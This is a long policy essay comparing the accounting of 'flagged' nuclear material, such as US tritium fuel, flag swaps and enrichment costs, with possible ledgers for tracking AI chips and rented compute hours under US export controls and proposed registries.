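The government had begun to prepare a year before Paducah closed. In May 2012 the department transferred depleted uranium to an energy company, which paid USEC to enrich it again. The energy company agreed to sell most of the resulting LEU to TVA from 2015. The department expected this to fuel one tritium reactor for up to 15 years. It has also been making more unflagged LEU by downblending, which means diluting highly enriched uranium from its Cold War stock with less enriched uranium.

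Flag swaps also saved unflagged LEU for tritium production. Suppose a fuel fabricator has 20 tonnes of unflagged LEU for an ordinary power station and 20 tonnes of the same enrichment with a Canadian flag for Watts Bar 1. If it exchanges the flags, Watts Bar gets unflagged fuel and the ordinary station gets fuel with a Canadian flag. TVA's fuel suppliers made three such swaps in 2014 and 2015, and officials told GAO that they expected one or two more a year.

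Such a swap deliberately does what the displacement objection describes, putting foreign-flagged uranium into a civil reactor so that unflagged uranium can serve the weapons programme. Canada's flag still covers 20 tonnes, so Canada has lost nothing it was promised. It is less clear whether the swap meets Australia's terms, because Australia requires an operational reason for each swap and may not have intended saving uranium for warhead tritium to count. GAO does not report which countries' flags these three swaps moved.

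The projected end of the stock has shifted several times:

| Date of estimate | Unflagged LEU for tritium lasts until | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Mid-2030s, or mid-2020s with a second reactor | Draft department plan |
| May 2014 | 2027 | Fuel supply plan for tritium |
| October 2015 | 2038–2041 | Department plan, with more downblending and flag swaps |
| August 2026 | Early 2040s | GAO's review, with two TVA reactors making tritium |

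The 2015 projection came from a plan that the Department of Energy (2015) sent to Congress. Lyman (2015), in *No Rush to Build a U.S. Military Enrichment Plant*, pointed out that the plan's findings showed the country would not need new military enrichment capacity for decades. The projected date has hardly changed since, even though TVA now uses a second reactor.

Neither agency has published how much of the extension came from swaps. Downblending probably contributed more, because it adds unflagged LEU to the stock, while a swap only keeps existing unflagged LEU from going to an ordinary power station. The department expects to finish downblending in 2027. After that, the stock can only shrink until a new plant opens.

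### What new unflagged enrichment will cost

NNSA, the agency responsible for American warheads, estimates that supplying unflagged enriched uranium will cost about $36.8 billion through 2052 and $140 billion through 2105. GAO calls the longer estimate preliminary and did not assess its reliability. The longer estimate covers tritium as well as fuel for submarines and aircraft carriers, and it includes decades of operating the plants and then closing them. It also assumes the most expensive option, in which the main plant uses only a small centrifuge that is still in development.

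Estimates from 2018 were far lower, ranging from $3.8 billion to $8.3 billion for the small centrifuge and from $7.5 billion to $14 billion for a larger one, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 22 No. 37*. But GAO warned at the time that they covered only the first step, LEU for tritium.

Actual spending is still much smaller. In September 2025 NNSA gave a subsidiary of BWXT, a nuclear services company, a contract worth up to $1.5 billion to license, build and run a pilot plant for the small centrifuge in Erwin, Tennessee. Bloomberg Law's *US Awards BWXT $1.5 Billion Sole-Source Enrichment Contract* (2025) reported that NNSA invited no competing bids and will pay through separate task orders. Federal Compass' *Domestic Uranium Enrichment Centrifuge Experiment Pilot Plant*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, lists about $110 million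 as committed so far. Congress appropriated another $120 million in 2025 to speed up the wider programme. The pilot plant should start limited operations in 2035. NNSA says the technology will not make fuel for commercial power stations.

NNSA also plans to install one or two sets of 120 large centrifuges in Piketon, Ohio. It hopes to produce the first unflagged LEU there in fiscal year 2030. Two sets would supply about a fifth of the LEU needed for tritium production. As of April 2026, NNSA was evaluating a company's proposal and expected to award the contract within the year.

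A single material in a centrifuge can be enough to flag the uranium it enriches. Centrus, the successor to USEC, already runs 16 large centrifuges of American design at Piketon, but their uranium is flagged because the carbon fibre in the rotors came with peaceful-use restrictions. Centrus chose that fibre because it was cheaper and says it has since found an American-owned supplier. An earlier version of the plant had foreign parts in its feed and withdrawal equipment. USEC designed a way to bypass them when enriching uranium for military use, and a senior NNSA official told GAO that the foreign government concerned had agreed to this.

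### How much of the cost comes from flags

Flags on tritium fuel account for only part of these billions. By the 2050s NNSA wants capacity for 1.7 million units of separative work a year, 500,000 for tritium and 1.2 million for naval fuel. The narrow reading of the Washington Agreement would help with tritium but probably not with naval fuel, because uranium that drives a warship is hard to describe as peaceful use. Urenco's New Mexico plant supplies about a third of the 15 million units that American power reactors need each year, so the tritium reactors would take about a tenth of its output. If the government bought that fuel, it would need new enrichment in the 2050s, when the Navy's uranium ran out, instead of in the early 2040s.

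The United States has therefore accepted a large cost that it could have tried to avoid. It had a plausible legal argument, and by Urenco's account the European governments had raised no objection. Its annual reports to partners would not have revealed the change, because the fuel would still have been listed as flagged spent fuel. This is good evidence that a flag can affect what a weapon state does, even when nobody is checking.

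The American case is weaker evidence that other states would do the same. The United States puts its own flags on material around the world and wants other governments to interpret them strictly. Some of the department's reasons for the policy, such as keeping the expertise to detect secret enrichment plants abroad, would also be reasons to build an American plant if there were no flags, so the government might have paid for some of this capacity anyway.

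The rule has not obviously reduced the supply of tritium. In 2014, output was below plan because tritium leaked from the rods into the reactor's cooling water, which limited how many rods TVA could use. The flags have determined which uranium the government may use and how soon it must build a plant, but there is no sign they have left a warhead without tritium.

Bookkeeping has postponed the new plant, making the rule cheaper to follow. The country's other 94 large power reactors can run on flagged fuel, so swaps can direct unflagged LEU to the two that make tritium, but only while unflagged LEU remains. Russia and China have their own enrichment industries, so they can probably keep producing unflagged uranium for their weapons programmes while importing flagged uranium for their power stations.

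## Keeping such a ledger for AI chips

Fuel plants mix uranium, but each AI chip has a serial number from the factory and remains a separate object when it is resold or moved to another country. A ledger could therefore record conditions against individual chips, and would not need equivalence or proportionality to track them from one owner to the next. Equivalence becomes necessary only if a government sets limits on total computing performance instead of individual chips, as the United States did in January 2025.

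### Counting chips or counting performance

American export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data centre chip, can do about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The main category of controlled chips starts at a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with high performance relative to their area, according to *The Parting Blow*, a summary of the January 2025 rules by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

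A ledger that lists chips by serial number would largely avoid some of the problems that GAO found in the nuclear accounts. A site cannot pass on a chip that the ledger places somewhere else, so it cannot run a negative balance. An inspector can also read the serial numbers in a server room and see from the ledger which chips are flagged, whereas no measurement can show which uranium is flagged.

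Measuring chips in TPP makes them easier to total and lets officials compare different models, but it treats unlike chips as equal. A thousand H100s have a combined TPP of 16 million, the same as 10,000 chips rated at 1,600 each. Nvidia's later H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but about three quarters more memory, so it handles large models better. If an operator moved a flag from 1,000 H200s to 1,000 H100s, a ledger in TPP would still balance, although the better chips would have lost their conditions. Limiting exchanges to chips of the same model would prevent this, much as American sites may swap flags without approval only between lots of identical enrichment.

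### The quotas of January 2025

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion is the closest any government has come to a ledger of chips measured by total processing performance (TPP). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls American exports, issued it in the last days of the Biden administration. The framework sorted countries into three tiers. Officials would normally approve licences for a list of close partners and refuse them for Macau and for countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Every other country was allocated 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, and officials would presume approval up to that figure and refusal beyond it.

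Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* put the allocation at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government could double it by agreeing to certain terms with the United States.

According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS would have counted exports and re-exports from 1 January 2025 and charged each licensed chip to the account of the country that hosted it. A licence for 2,000 H100s for a company in a middle-tier country would have added 32 million TPP to that country's account, about 4% of its allocation. A public dashboard would have shown each country's allocation and the TPP licensed to date.

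A country could receive chips beyond the 790 million allocation, because some companies could obtain allocations of their own. BIS gives the example of a company that first buys under licence, with its purchases counted against its host country's allocation, and then becomes a "national validated end user". After that, its purchases count against its own separate allocation in that country. Such a company could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. That is more than six times the allocation for the whole country.

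Companies from the closest partner countries could obtain a wider authorisation, which let them place at most 25% of their computing power outside those countries and less than 7% in any single country outside the group. A percentage limit is harder to track than a fixed one. Suppose a company has a million chips of one model, 240,000 of them outside the partner countries. If it scraps 100,000 old chips at home, its share abroad rises from 24% to 26.7%, and it has broken the limit without exporting anything. BIS would have needed figures for the company's entire stock, including the chips it had scrapped.

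None of this was put into practice. Companies had 120 days to comply, and as that period was ending in May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework. American industry and partner governments had protested against it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The regulations stayed on the books until 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect and formally removed them. According to that rule, the framework "has never been enforced". The dashboard's last update is dated 15 January 2025, so there is no record of how the accounts would have handled a year of real trade.

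### When a condition attaches

Uranium is usually flagged when it crosses a border, which would be too late for many chips. A company in California may design a chip, a factory in Taiwan may make it, and a third company may build it into a server. The chip may then reach its buyer in Singapore without ever entering the United States.

American law covers such a chip through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to certain goods made abroad with American technology. BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope when it rescinded the rest of the 2025 framework. The rule's effect is similar to that of the flags nuclear material acquires from enrichment machines.

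Chip factories must also presume from the start that certain advanced chips they make are controlled data centre chips, unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule left them fewer ways to do so.

Researchers who have proposed chip registries also want to start early. Shavit (2023) argued for monitoring the supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of untracked chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) draws on that paper and several others to propose a registry of the most advanced chips, run by the United States and its allies. Manufacturers would give each chip a unique digital or physical identity, and producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer from the factory to the data centre and finally to destruction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar system under an international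 body, which would record each chip's declared purpose next to its serial number.

Starting the ledger at the factory also covers chips sold domestically. If an American buyer smuggles 100 of these chips abroad, a ledger that begins with the export licence has no entry for them, because nobody applied for a licence.

### Resale, retransfer and changes of use

The American rules for chips depend on where the company that receives them and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, whereas the flag on a batch of uranium stays the same when its owner changes. If a Chinese group bought a data centre operator in Singapore, the legal position of the operator's chips could change even if the chips never moved.

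A ledger for AI chips would have to record more than the owner. BIS notes that one company may own the data centre and another the chips in it, while others may provide physical or digital security or have access to the computing power. Under the 2025 framework, the owner of the chips would have applied for validated status and told BIS who the others were.

American rules on reselling chips are in one respect stricter than the rules for uranium. Two Japanese utilities can trade flagged uranium without asking Australia, because Japan remains bound by the same promise. The chip rules cover a "transfer (in-country)" as well as a re-export. Since November 2026, a company has needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to pass them on within those countries. BIS considers the risk of chips being diverted to be higher than normal in these five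 countries.

According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), recipient companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter, rather than the data centre that holds the chips, files monthly reports.

How officials decide on a licence depends on the destination:

- For the United Arab Emirates and for two groups of countries that BIS regards as sensitive but has not put under an arms embargo, they presume approval.
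- For Macau, China and the other embargoed countries, they presume refusal, but they consider some less advanced chips case by case.

The United States has let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in this way, but the company had stopped those sales by December 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. A bill called the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of the next generation of chips to China for at least 18 months.

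The November rule also contains something close to a flag. Any data centre in the world needs a licence for chips that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from embargoed countries or Macau. That threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The requirement applies no matter who first exported the chips, even if a data centre starts serving such customers years later. It also still applies to chips built into a foreign product, whereas American controls on many other goods end once the American content of a foreign product is small enough.

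However, sellers pass this condition on by notifying their buyers, without anything like the paired forms that NMMSS compares. A buyer four sales later may never have received the notice.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would add the missing reporting requirements. Governments would give an international body at least 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips, even within one country. For transfers between countries, both governments would arrange the chips' route, custody and receipt with that body. The register would list each chip's location, type, serial number if it has one, and the equipment that links it to other chips.

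### Swapping 1,000 chips for 1,000 others

A chip ledger could also allow flag swaps, but whether a swap makes sense depends on the condition.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia holds 1,000 H200s under an American licence, and a company in Japan holds 1,000 identical chips with no conditions. They ask to exchange flags without moving any chips. The table shows how the exchange would affect four kinds of condition.

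| Condition on the Malaysian chips | Position after the book entry |
|---|---|
| No military use | 1,000 H200s are still under the ban, but they are in Japan |
| No resale to China | 1,000 H200s are still under the ban, but the chips in Malaysia are free to go |
| Must stay at a named site in Malaysia | The chips in Japan break the condition at once |
| Count towards a limit on chips in Malaysia | The books show 1,000 fewer chips in Malaysia, but they are all still there |

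The ban on military use can move from one set of chips to another because, like the promise behind most nuclear flags, it applies to a quantity. A supplier that wants 1,000 chips kept out of military work can accept any identical 1,000. As with uranium, the weakness is that a swap could free chips for military use in the country whose army most wants them.

Rules on where a chip may be cannot be transferred to another chip, because they concern one object in one place. A flag restricting a chip to one site makes no sense on a chip at another site, and a limit on the computing power in a country has to count the chips physically there. If officials allowed the swap under a Malaysian quota, the country would gain room for another 16 million TPP without giving up any chips.

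The ban on resale to China is a harder case. The United States requires licences for Malaysia because it thinks chips are more likely to leak from there. The swap would keep the same number of chips under the ban, but it would lift the ban from the chips most likely to leak and place it on chips that would probably have stayed in Japan anyway. The American test for nuclear swaps across a border would catch this if officials looked at both directions. Getting the same result by air freight would mean shipping 1,000 chips without conditions to Malaysia, which now requires a BIS licence.

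Owners would also gain less from swapping chips than from swapping uranium. A thousand H200s fit into 125 servers, which a cargo aircraft can carry, and the freight would cost little compared with the servers. Because nobody mixes chips together, owners do not need to gather scattered flags onto one batch.

Substitution would be useful for warranty replacements, where the flag should pass from the failed chip to the new one. A ledger can record this with two entries, one marking the old serial number as returned and one flagging the new serial number, provided that somebody confirms the manufacturer received the old chip.

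### Broken chips and the yearly count

Plutonium outlasts any agreement, but chips wear out or become obsolete within years, so a chip ledger would have to close entries far more often than a nuclear one. Owners could exploit this by reporting working chips as failed. If a data centre with 10,000 H100s reported that 3% of them failed each year and sold those chips to a smuggler instead of scrapping them, 900 chips would be missing after three years. Their combined TPP would be 14.4 million, which is above the licence threshold in the November rule.

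The draft treaty would treat broken, defective and surplus chips as working ones until the international body had arranged to certify their destruction. Governments could not destroy chips without supervision, so owners would have to store broken chips until an inspector came.

Chips in storage are easy to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that AI chips need server racks, cooling and network equipment to run, so an inspector who finds them stacked on a table can be sure they are not operating.

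For chips in use, the yearly inventory would be a list of serial numbers. It would be more informative than a nuclear inventory because inspectors could identify each missing chip. If the books list 1,000 flagged chips and the inspector finds 980, the ledger shows which 20 are gone, who bought them and when someone last saw them. Counting chips also involves no measurement error. The draft treaty would reduce the number of places to visit by requiring governments to gather their AI chips into declared facilities, which inspectors could reach within 12 hours from an international airport.

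An operator could still deceive inspectors in two ways. It can copy a serial number from one machine's label onto another, so inspectors need to verify the identity of the chip itself, usually with a cryptographic key stored inside it. It can also borrow chips from elsewhere to fill the racks if it knows the date of the visit. Inspectors could limit this by visiting at short notice or by checking several sites on the same day.

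The ledger would need rules for when a national total is enough. A supplier that cared only about military use could accept one figure for each country, as Australia does for its uranium in the United States, but one that wanted to keep chips out of particular places would need a list by site, which companies would be much less willing to share.

### Checking where a chip is

Uranium cannot report its own position, but a chip connected to a network can answer a message, and the time it takes to answer limits how far away it can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and the message has to go there and back:

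greatest possible distance = ½ × reply time × 200,000 km per second

If a server in Singapore gets a response from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds to respond. The fast response therefore rules out Guangzhou, but it does not show whether the chip is in Singapore or across the strait in Malaysia. A slow response might mean that the chip has moved, or just that the network was busy. To tie a chip to one site, the supplier would need servers very close to that site.

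The answer must also come from the chip itself. Otherwise, a smuggler could leave a small computer in Singapore to reply for chips in China. Having each chip sign its answers with its own key prevents this.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool can already do part of this. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips across data centres. Since 30 November 2026, Nvidia has required cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to install it, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. When BIS inspects a provider, the tool is meant to confirm which chips the provider has and where they are. It covers more than 100,000 chips so far. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites in person after delivery, but it has not announced penalties for those who refuse, according to TechRadar's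 *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool uses a program on each server to read data about the chips and send it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine. The tool does not offer this feature for the older generation, which includes the H100 and H200, so the evidence is weakest for the chips that have been on the market longest. Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will establish a chip's location during an audit. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses communication delays as well as data from the servers.

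Congress may soon require some form of check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced chips and notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but the two chambers had not yet voted on this one.

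How much the Chip Security Act would change depends on what the Commerce Department chooses. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be software, hardware or a physical measure, and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would be enough. The result could range from something like the yearly nuclear inventory to a signal from every chip that comes online. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which would give operators time to hide things before the auditors come.

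Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether the signal is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, wrote in March 2026 that the Act's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Two weeks later, Nvidia decided to impose its own tool on foreign cloud providers, which suggests that at least the simpler version is feasible.

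### What a ledger would have caught

The largest figure in the public record comes from a criminal case. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to the Chinese-language service of Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet, citing NBC. These are charges rather than convictions. The department had also described several cases in which American chips were sold to one company and then went on to China.

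If a server with eight chips cost $300,000, the $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 servers, or some 67,000 chips. The true number is probably lower, because the $2.5 billion also covers other technology. But 67,000 H100s would have a combined TPP of about 1.1 billion, more than the 2025 framework allowed a middle-tier country over three years. One case is not enough to estimate how many chips smugglers have moved in total.

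If a smuggler set up a company in a third country, bought servers from a dealer, and sold them on to China, some of the ledger's entries would work much better than others.

| Step in the ledger | What the smuggler does | Would it expose the diversion? |
|---|---|---|
| Sale and declared use | Gives a false purpose | Only if someone investigates the buyer |
| Receipt | Confirms that the servers have arrived | No, the forms match |
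| Resale to China | Files nothing | No |
| Yearly count of serial numbers | Cannot produce the chips | Yes, up to a year later |
| Location check | Chips do not answer, or answer too slowly | Yes, at the next check |

Transfer reports are good for catching honest mistakes, such as a wrong serial number or a shipment that somebody forgot to enter. They cannot reveal a sale that both parties want to hide, and the ledger would still list the chips at the company that first bought them. Only a check on the chips themselves would show that they had moved.

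Fast detection matters more for chips than for uranium. A smuggler's shell company may have closed by the time an inspector arrives a year later, and the chips will have been training models in the meantime. Weekly location checks would give officials a better chance of finding the people responsible, but officials would still not get the chips back.

### Privacy, cost and sovereignty

A customer may object that a program on its servers could reveal how busy its chips are, when it is training a model, or where its data centres are. Fleet Intelligence does send performance data to Nvidia, which also supplies most of its customers' competitors.

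A ledger would not need most of this. To know whether a flagged chip is still where it should be, a government needs its serial number, its holder and a signed answer from roughly the right place. A test based on response delay gives the chip's maximum distance, not its address. Nvidia has open-sourced the program that runs on the servers, so customers can check what it collects, but they have to trust the company with the data after that. Proposals that involve collecting more information would be harder to reconcile with commercial secrecy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, for example, proposes that outside auditors review logs of how much the chips were used and who entered the building.

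The bookkeeping should cost little. NMMSS costs about $4 to run for each transaction record. At that rate, if a chip generated ten records over its life, tracking it would cost about $40, while the chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Inspections would cost far more, especially if the chips were spread across small data centres in many countries. Chipmakers would also have to pay for new security features and for staff to investigate alarms.

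The industry is more worried about losing sales. Opponents of the Chip Security Act, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, fear that it would harm exports. Three companies that develop location technology argued the opposite in a letter to congressional leaders, saying that reliable verification would speed up export approvals and open new markets. They acknowledged that they would benefit. The uranium trade gives their argument some support, since Australia could not begin regular uranium exports to India until the two governments had agreed on how to account for the material. However, buyers with a choice of suppliers may prefer untracked chips, as many utilities prefer uranium without flags.

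Sovereignty is the hardest of the three objections to answer, because the chip rules are not backed by treaties the way nuclear flags are. Malaysia has not made the United States a promise about chips like the one Japan made Australia about uranium, yet a Malaysian company now needs an American licence to pass chips to another company in the same city. BIS has also warned that it may impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. Allies were among those who protested against the 2025 framework, even though it offered governments larger allocations in return for an agreement.

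Foster plans a bill that would go further than any nuclear flag by requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. Washington could then in effect switch off a data centre in another country, whereas a uranium supplier can only refuse consent, stop further deliveries or ask for its material back. A ledger does not require this power, and a government that wanted other countries to join one would probably do better to leave it out.

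Governments that dislike American inspectors could keep the records themselves. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. If Malaysia also recorded serial numbers and agreed to share them, American officials could compare them with the manufacturers' sales records, as Australia and the United States compare their uranium accounts. Malaysia would then decide what information left the country, and the United States could check its exporters' reports.

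## Keeping such a ledger for compute hours

A register of chips shows who holds each one, but a company can use a chip without holding it. If a data centre in Malaysia rents 1,000 flagged H100s to a Chinese company, the chips stay where the register lists them, but the computing power goes to a customer that could not have bought them. To apply the supplier's conditions to that customer, a ledger would have to count chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.

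### How companies rent and resell compute

The largest customers lease whole clusters of chips for years. Oracle had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent for five years, but cancelled in early November 2026 after American officials expressed concerns, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Over its full term, the lease would have supplied about 4.4 billion chip-hours. DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* reports that the AI developer Anthropic and the cloud company Nscale had already signed a first $45 billion deal in August 2026.

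Smaller customers rent by the hour or pay by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. SiliconANGLE's *Multi-tenancy expands secure enterprise AI infrastructure* (2026) describes how operators turn idle chips into services that charge by the token. One chip can then serve many customers in the same hour, and a ledger would have to divide the hour among them. Dividing it by tokens would be fair only if all customers used the same model, because a large model needs more computation per token than a small one.

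Customers can also resell what they rent. An AI developer may run its models on rented chips and sell access to those models. Each company in the chain bills its own customer and may know little about who that customer sells to. American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, an intermediary that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and once planned to rent space in a Malaysian data centre.

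ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. The figure is rough, because ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third and it has since changed its model.

### Why an hour is harder to audit than a kilogram

Customers use chip-hours as the chips produce them, so a data centre cannot store the hours that nobody rents at night and sell them the next day. An inspector who arrives a month later has no stored compute to weigh, and will find the same 10,000 chips in the racks whether they spent the month idle, ranking videos or training a forbidden model. The inspector has to rely on the electricity bill, the invoices, and the records of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips.

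Compute hours are easier to account for than uranium in one respect: a site cannot produce more of them than its number of chips multiplied by the hours in the month, and an inspector can check both numbers. Hours sold, hours the operator used itself, idle hours and hours lost to repairs must add up to that total. An operator who wants to hide work therefore has to record it under a false heading, most obviously as idle time.

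Overdrafts would be more serious in a ledger of compute hours than in the nuclear accounts. A fuel plant that delivers more flagged uranium than it has can obtain the missing flags a few months later, and the supplier loses nothing. If a data centre sells more unflagged hours in June than it has, some of June's customers must have run their work on flagged chips. Spare unflagged hours in July would make the yearly total balance but would not change that. The ledger would therefore need to balance over short periods, perhaps every day.

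### Sharing out 2.88 million flagged hours

A hypothetical site has 10,000 identical chips, 4,000 of them flagged. In a 720-hour month it can produce 7.2 million chip-hours, 2.88 million (40%) of them from flagged chips. One customer buys 1 million chip-hours.

Under proportionality, the customer's hours have the same flagged share as the site's, so the ledger records 400,000 flagged hours for the customer. If the operator may choose which hours to assign, it can give the customer only unflagged ones, and the ledger records no flagged hours for that customer. If the site sells all its hours, the other customers' 6.2 million hours then include all 2.88 million flagged ones, and their flagged share rises to 46%.

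The two rules have very different effects on a supplier's conditions:

| Condition on the 4,000 chips | Under proportionality | If the operator chooses |
|---|---|---|
| No military work | The site can accept no military customers | Military customers can buy up to 4.32 million hours |
| At most 500,000 flagged hours a month for foreign companies | Foreign companies can buy up to 1.25 million hours | Foreign companies can buy up to 4.82 million hours |
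| The supplier must learn who used the flagged hours | The operator must report every customer | The operator reports only the customers it assigned to flagged chips |

Proportionality makes a ban on a particular kind of work very strict. Since 40% of every hour counts as flagged, a single hour of military work would break a ban on such work, so the supplier of 4,000 chips would in effect control what all 10,000 may do. Owners of the other 6,000 chips would object, and a second supplier with the opposite demands could make the site unusable.

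The same ban is very weak under operator choice. The 4,000 flagged chips can take over civilian work from unflagged chips, which frees up to 2.88 million hours a month on those chips for the military. Imported uranium can free domestic uranium for weapons in the same way.

Idle time gives the operator more discretion over how many flagged hours to report. If the chips are busy only 70% of the time, customers use 5.04 million hours, of which about 2 million would be flagged under proportionality. An operator who chose the allocation instead could assign all 2.16 million idle hours to the flagged chips and report only 720,000 flagged hours in use.

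A data centre does not strictly need either rule, because its scheduler can record which chip ran which job, and each hour could carry the flag of its chip. But the operator decides where to run each job, so tracing hours this way leaves it as free as operator choice would, with better evidence of which chips were used. A supplier that wanted tracing to restrict the operator would have to add a rule about which jobs may run on which chips, or require the operator to keep the flagged chips in a separate cluster.

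Tracing also doesn't settle how to treat a model trained on both flagged and unflagged chips. If a training run uses 5,000 chips for 200 hours, and 2,000 of the chips are flagged, 400,000 of its million chip-hours are flagged. Plutonium from mixed fuel can carry a flag on 40% of its weight, but nobody can put a condition on 40% of a model. The flag has to cover the whole model or none of it, and the model can be copied at almost no cost, so counting quantities no longer helps. The abandoned 2025 framework for chip exports included a control on the weights of advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training), but that control disappeared along with the framework's quotas, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

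### Whether an hour on one chip equals an hour on another

Data centres run several generations of chips side by side, so equivalence would require an exchange rate between them. The rate could be based on prices, operations or TPP, the American performance measure.

Each model of chip has its own rental price, and companies such as Silicon Data publish price indexes for individual models. Price reflects memory and networking, which a count of operations leaves out, but it also changes with demand and contract length. If an hour on an older chip cost $2 and an hour on a newer one $5, a flag on 1 million older hours would convert into 400,000 newer ones. If the newer chip's price then fell to $4, the same flag would convert into 500,000 hours, although nothing in either data centre had changed.

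The European Union counts operations. Its AI Act places extra duties on the developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to estimate the total from hardware:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

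Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches. The European Commission (2025) gives the example of a language model trained for 370,000 hours on H100s. At a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the training took about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. At the same rates, the site with 10,000 chips would pass the 10²⁵ threshold after about 5.6 million chip-hours, or just over three weeks.

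For a mixture of chips, the Commission averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each. The flagged share changes if the ledger counts operations instead of hours. Suppose the 4,000 flagged chips in the example are A100s, an older model that the Commission rates at 300 trillion operations per second, and the 6,000 unflagged ones are H100s. The flagged chips still supply 40% of the hours, but only 17% of the operations. Under proportionality, a customer who buys 1 million hours would receive 400,000 flagged hours if the ledger counts hours, or the equivalent of 168,000 if it counts operations. Uranium accountants face the same choice when batches of different enrichment are blended, because they can divide the flag by total weight or by uranium-235.

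The European and American measures also treat precision, the number of bits a chip uses to represent each number, differently. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an hour of 8-bit work counts for about twice as much in Europe as an hour of 16-bit work. The American measure, TPP, multiplies operations by bit length, so the two hours count about the same.

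None of these measures was designed for a ledger that has to balance. Developers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%, so an estimate of the customer's 1 million hours could be off by 300,000. They also have to sort their hours by purpose. Computation that generated private training data counts, even if the developer discarded most of the data, but failed research experiments and safety tests of the finished model do not. Two developers with identical bills could therefore report different totals.

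Hours on the same model of chip can differ too. A customer can get 1 million hours from 1,000 chips in about six weeks or from 10,000 chips in about four days, and only the second suits a very large training run. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as useful for training the most advanced models. By that count, rented chips are about a third of China's supply, compared with a fifth when all chips are included. If a flag moved from an hour in a large cluster to an hour on an isolated server, the chip model and TPP would stay the same, but the flag would matter much less. A cautious supplier would allow exchanges only between hours on the same chip model, in clusters of similar size, on the same day, and few operators would have a reason to ask for one.

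### What happened with electricity certificates

Customers use both electricity and compute as they are produced, so electricity is a closer parallel than uranium in this respect. Power stations feed a common grid, and nobody can tell whose electricity reaches a factory. In Europe and the United States, a wind farm can therefore receive a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates. It may sell the certificate separately from the power, and the buyer cancels it in a registry to claim that it used renewable electricity. The registry gives each certificate its own number so that two buyers cannot cancel the same one.

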